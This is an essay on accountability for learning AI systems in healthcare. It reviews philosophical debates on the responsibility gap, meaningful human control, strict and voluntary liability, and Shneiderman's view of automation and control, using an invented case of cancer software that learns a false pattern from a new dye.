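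Human accountability doesn't have to include checking every decision. Suppose the software handles 10,000 requests a month and refuses 1,000. A doctor who spent three minutes on every request would need 500 hours. If 100 of the refused patients asked for an explanation and the doctor spent half an hour on each, the work would take 50 hours. But this would miss patients who were wrongly refused and never asked, and the figures on appeals against nursing-facility denials suggest there could be many. In the same 500 hours it would take to check every request briefly, the doctor could review every refusal for half an hour before it took effect.

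### The responsibility gap

Human accountability for a system requires someone who can appropriately be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for machines that learn, there may be no such person.

He starts from the premise that we can hold someone responsible only if she knows the relevant facts about what she is doing and has enough control to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use these conditions to decide who is responsible. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it. Similarly, an operator who reads a machine's manual learns what the machine will do and so gains control over it.

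Machines that learn break this arrangement. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. But a neural network stores what it has learned across many numbers that nobody can read directly, so the programmer can only test it and watch what it does. If the machine keeps learning after it is sold, its behaviour also depends on experiences the programmer never saw. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, because the machine learns partly by trying things that don't work. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator can fairly be held responsible for such a mistake, and that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

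One of his examples is software that detects lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places without a pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he notes that the software would then be unnecessary.

The following invented case fits his description. A village clinic uses such software, which keeps learning from cases that a city hospital later confirms. For a few weeks, most of the samples stained with a new dye happen to come from people with cancer, and the software learns to treat the dye as a sign of the disease. It then diagnoses cancer in a healthy shopkeeper, who sells his shop to pay for chemotherapy. Two months later, the city hospital finds that he never had cancer. The clinic's nurse, who can't read biopsies, had followed the manual, and the developer had never seen the dye.

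Matthias's argument is weakest on what the developer must know. She could not have predicted this diagnosis, but she could have predicted that software learning from a small number of cases would sometimes pick up a false pattern. Matthias dismisses such general knowledge in a footnote, because statistics about a machine's performance can't guarantee that it won't make an error. But people are often responsible for risks without knowing whom they might hurt, as when a driver speeds past a school. If the developer knew that the software could learn false patterns and didn't recommend a second biopsy before treatment, it is reasonable to blame her.

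The gap also shrinks if the software stops learning before it goes on sale. The developer can then test the version that will be used on patients, although she may still be unable to explain a particular diagnosis. A gap remains if she tested carefully, warned the clinic about the risks she knew about, and still could not have foreseen the mistake.

### Meaningful human control

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides the replies to Matthias into those that doubt there is a gap, those that accept it without much concern, and those that consider it a real problem. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat the gap as a real problem that better design can prevent.

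The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners and governments wanted people to stay in control of such weapons but had no detailed account of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person take part in the process is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

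The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition because it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It gave the right answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

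The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, pilots normally defer to an aircraft's collision-avoidance system when they have only a split second to react, but they have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do.

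The shopkeeper's diagnosis fails the tracking condition because the software was responding to the dye and not to cancer. The clinic could have prevented this by using only the dye the developer had tested the software with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars could have separate lanes if they can't safely deal with cyclists.

Whether the diagnosis also fails the tracing condition depends on what people at the company and the clinic understood. Suppose an engineer knew that a change of dye could confuse the software, but thought the clinic was responsible for its diagnoses. The clinic's director accepted that responsibility, but didn't know that dyes mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a gap can arise when the necessary understanding is split between people like this, and here telling the director about the dye would have closed it.

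This account is more useful than Matthias's because it identifies what somebody should have done before the shopkeeper arrived. However, an organisation could appear to satisfy the tracing condition by training one junior employee and telling her she will take the blame. She would understand the danger, but she would also need the authority to stop the clinic from using the software, which she might not have.

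Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful control doesn't guarantee good decisions. For example, an insurer's software could track the company's wish to save money very closely. They leave open whose reasons a system should track, so two people could agree on the conditions for meaningful control and still disagree about whether an insurer's refusal to cover rehabilitation met them.

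### Denying that there is a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning in two cases. If responsibility for a harm can be traced to a person, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and it was a mistake to demand someone to blame.

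On this view, the shopkeeper can blame the developer if she ignored a risk she knew about. If nobody could reasonably have known, the shopkeeper has suffered a misfortune, like a patient with an unforeseeable reaction to a drug. This is a fair way to treat a single case. But Matthias worried that such cases would become more common as learning machines spread, and calling each one a misfortune doesn't show that he was wrong. A hospital choosing between two programs has a reason to prefer the one whose errors somebody could foresee, even if neither creates a gap in Tigard's sense.

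The philosopher Peter Königs is also sceptical. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he challenges people who worry about gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and why it would be bad. The shopkeeper's case shows why the second question is difficult. Suppose he receives full compensation and an honest explanation, and the developer corrects the software. He then lacks only someone to blame, which may matter to him but is much less serious than being left with nothing.

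Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI harms involve an abundance of responsibility, because many people share it. The developer built the software, the director installed it, and perhaps a health ministry approved its purchase. This view fits many real cases better than the idea of a responsibility gap, but it may not help the shopkeeper. If each of the three can blame the other two, he could wait years for an answer, so he needs a rule about whom to approach first.

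Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to an older debate about how much responsibility has to do with attitudes such as resentment. There may be nobody who is responsible in the sense of deserving the shopkeeper's resentment, but several parties could be responsible in the sense of having to explain what happened and put it right.

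### Welcoming some gaps

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are good because they can help with tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. People cope with such choices by pretending there was no conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. A machine doesn't suffer, so Danaher thinks giving it the decision can spare everyone that burden, provided people don't then look for a human to hold responsible.

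He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. It therefore doesn't excuse the software's misdiagnosis of the shopkeeper, because whether the shopkeeper had cancer was a question of fact.

Choosing the software's settings may still involve a tragic choice. Suppose that, for every 1,000 people tested, a cautious setting misses 2 cancers and wrongly diagnoses 60 healthy people, while a stricter one misses 8 cancers and wrongly diagnoses 20. The cautious setting spares 6 people a missed cancer but gives 40 more healthy people a false diagnosis. Matthias thought the developers in his example were right to prefer false alarms. Here, people chose the setting in advance, knowing these numbers, so there is no responsibility gap for Danaher to welcome. Danaher's argument would only support not blaming them for a reasonable decision.

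Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility for it. If hospital managers let software divide the budget between treatments, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a decision-maker is different from making the decision. Two farmers who disagree about a field may sensibly send the dispute to an arbitrator, and the ruling is still hers. This reply is convincing when the arbitrator is independent, but less so when the managers also chose the software's objectives, because they have then made part of the decision themselves.

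An insurer could abuse such delegation by describing every refusal as a tragic choice about scarce money. Danaher recognises this problem and wants organisations to justify the delegation openly beforehand. He also suggests that social insurance could compensate people for serious, unexpected harm without making any individual liable. But he allows that it may sometimes be better to use a system whose trade-offs nobody can see. Such a system might comfort a doctor after a triage decision, but it would leave the patient's family without an explanation.

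### Taking responsibility without fault

Another way to fill the gap is for people to accept responsibility voluntarily. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an article on medical AI, describes a proposal by Lang and colleagues that the main parties jointly assume responsibility for harm when no one would otherwise be responsible. In the shopkeeper's case, the developer and the clinic would agree before using the software to explain any wrong diagnosis, pay for the harm and correct the cause, even if neither had been careless.

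Similarly, the law can already make a company pay for harm from a dangerous activity without proof of negligence. The maker of the diabetic eye test also accepts liability for its software's results. Such arrangements would help the shopkeeper, because he wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew about dyes.

A developer who did nothing wrong can promise to explain and to pay, but she can't make herself deserve blame by volunteering for it, so such promises can't supply everything that Matthias thought was missing. For most patients, an explanation and compensation probably matter more than blame. Having to pay also gives the developer a reason to look for false patterns before the next patient is harmed.

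Whoever promises to take responsibility must have the money to pay and the power to change the software. The clinic's nurse would have neither, and if the clinic asked her to take responsibility, she might agree only to keep her job. A joint promise also needs one named contact. Otherwise, the shopkeeper will again hear each party blame the other.

### What "control" means

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so designers don't have to choose between them, and he recommends that most systems score high on both. A digital camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

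Another of his examples is the pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. A patient recovering from surgery presses a button when she wants more medicine. The pump measures out the dose, but gives nothing if she presses again too soon. She controls when she gets relief, and her doctor sets the dose and the waiting time. Automation increases the patient's control, because giving her the button would be unsafe without the pump's limits.

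People and software can control different things. Suppose a pain-medication pump measured a patient's breathing and pain and chose every dose itself. A doctor could still set the maximum dose, and a nurse could still stop the pump. More automation necessarily reduces human control if control means deciding each output. But if control means setting goals and limits and being able to stop the system, human control and automation can increase together. Even then, being able to stop the pump gives the nurse little control if she can't tell when to do it.

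Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as implanted defibrillators, should have high automation and low human control because they must act so quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could describe the same defibrillator as under meaningful human control, provided that it responds to the rhythms that justify a shock and that the cardiologist who programmed it understands its limits and her own responsibility. They would agree with Shneiderman about how the device works. But a law requiring "human control" of medical devices could ban the defibrillator under his meaning of the term, while under theirs it would require the cardiologist to program the device properly.
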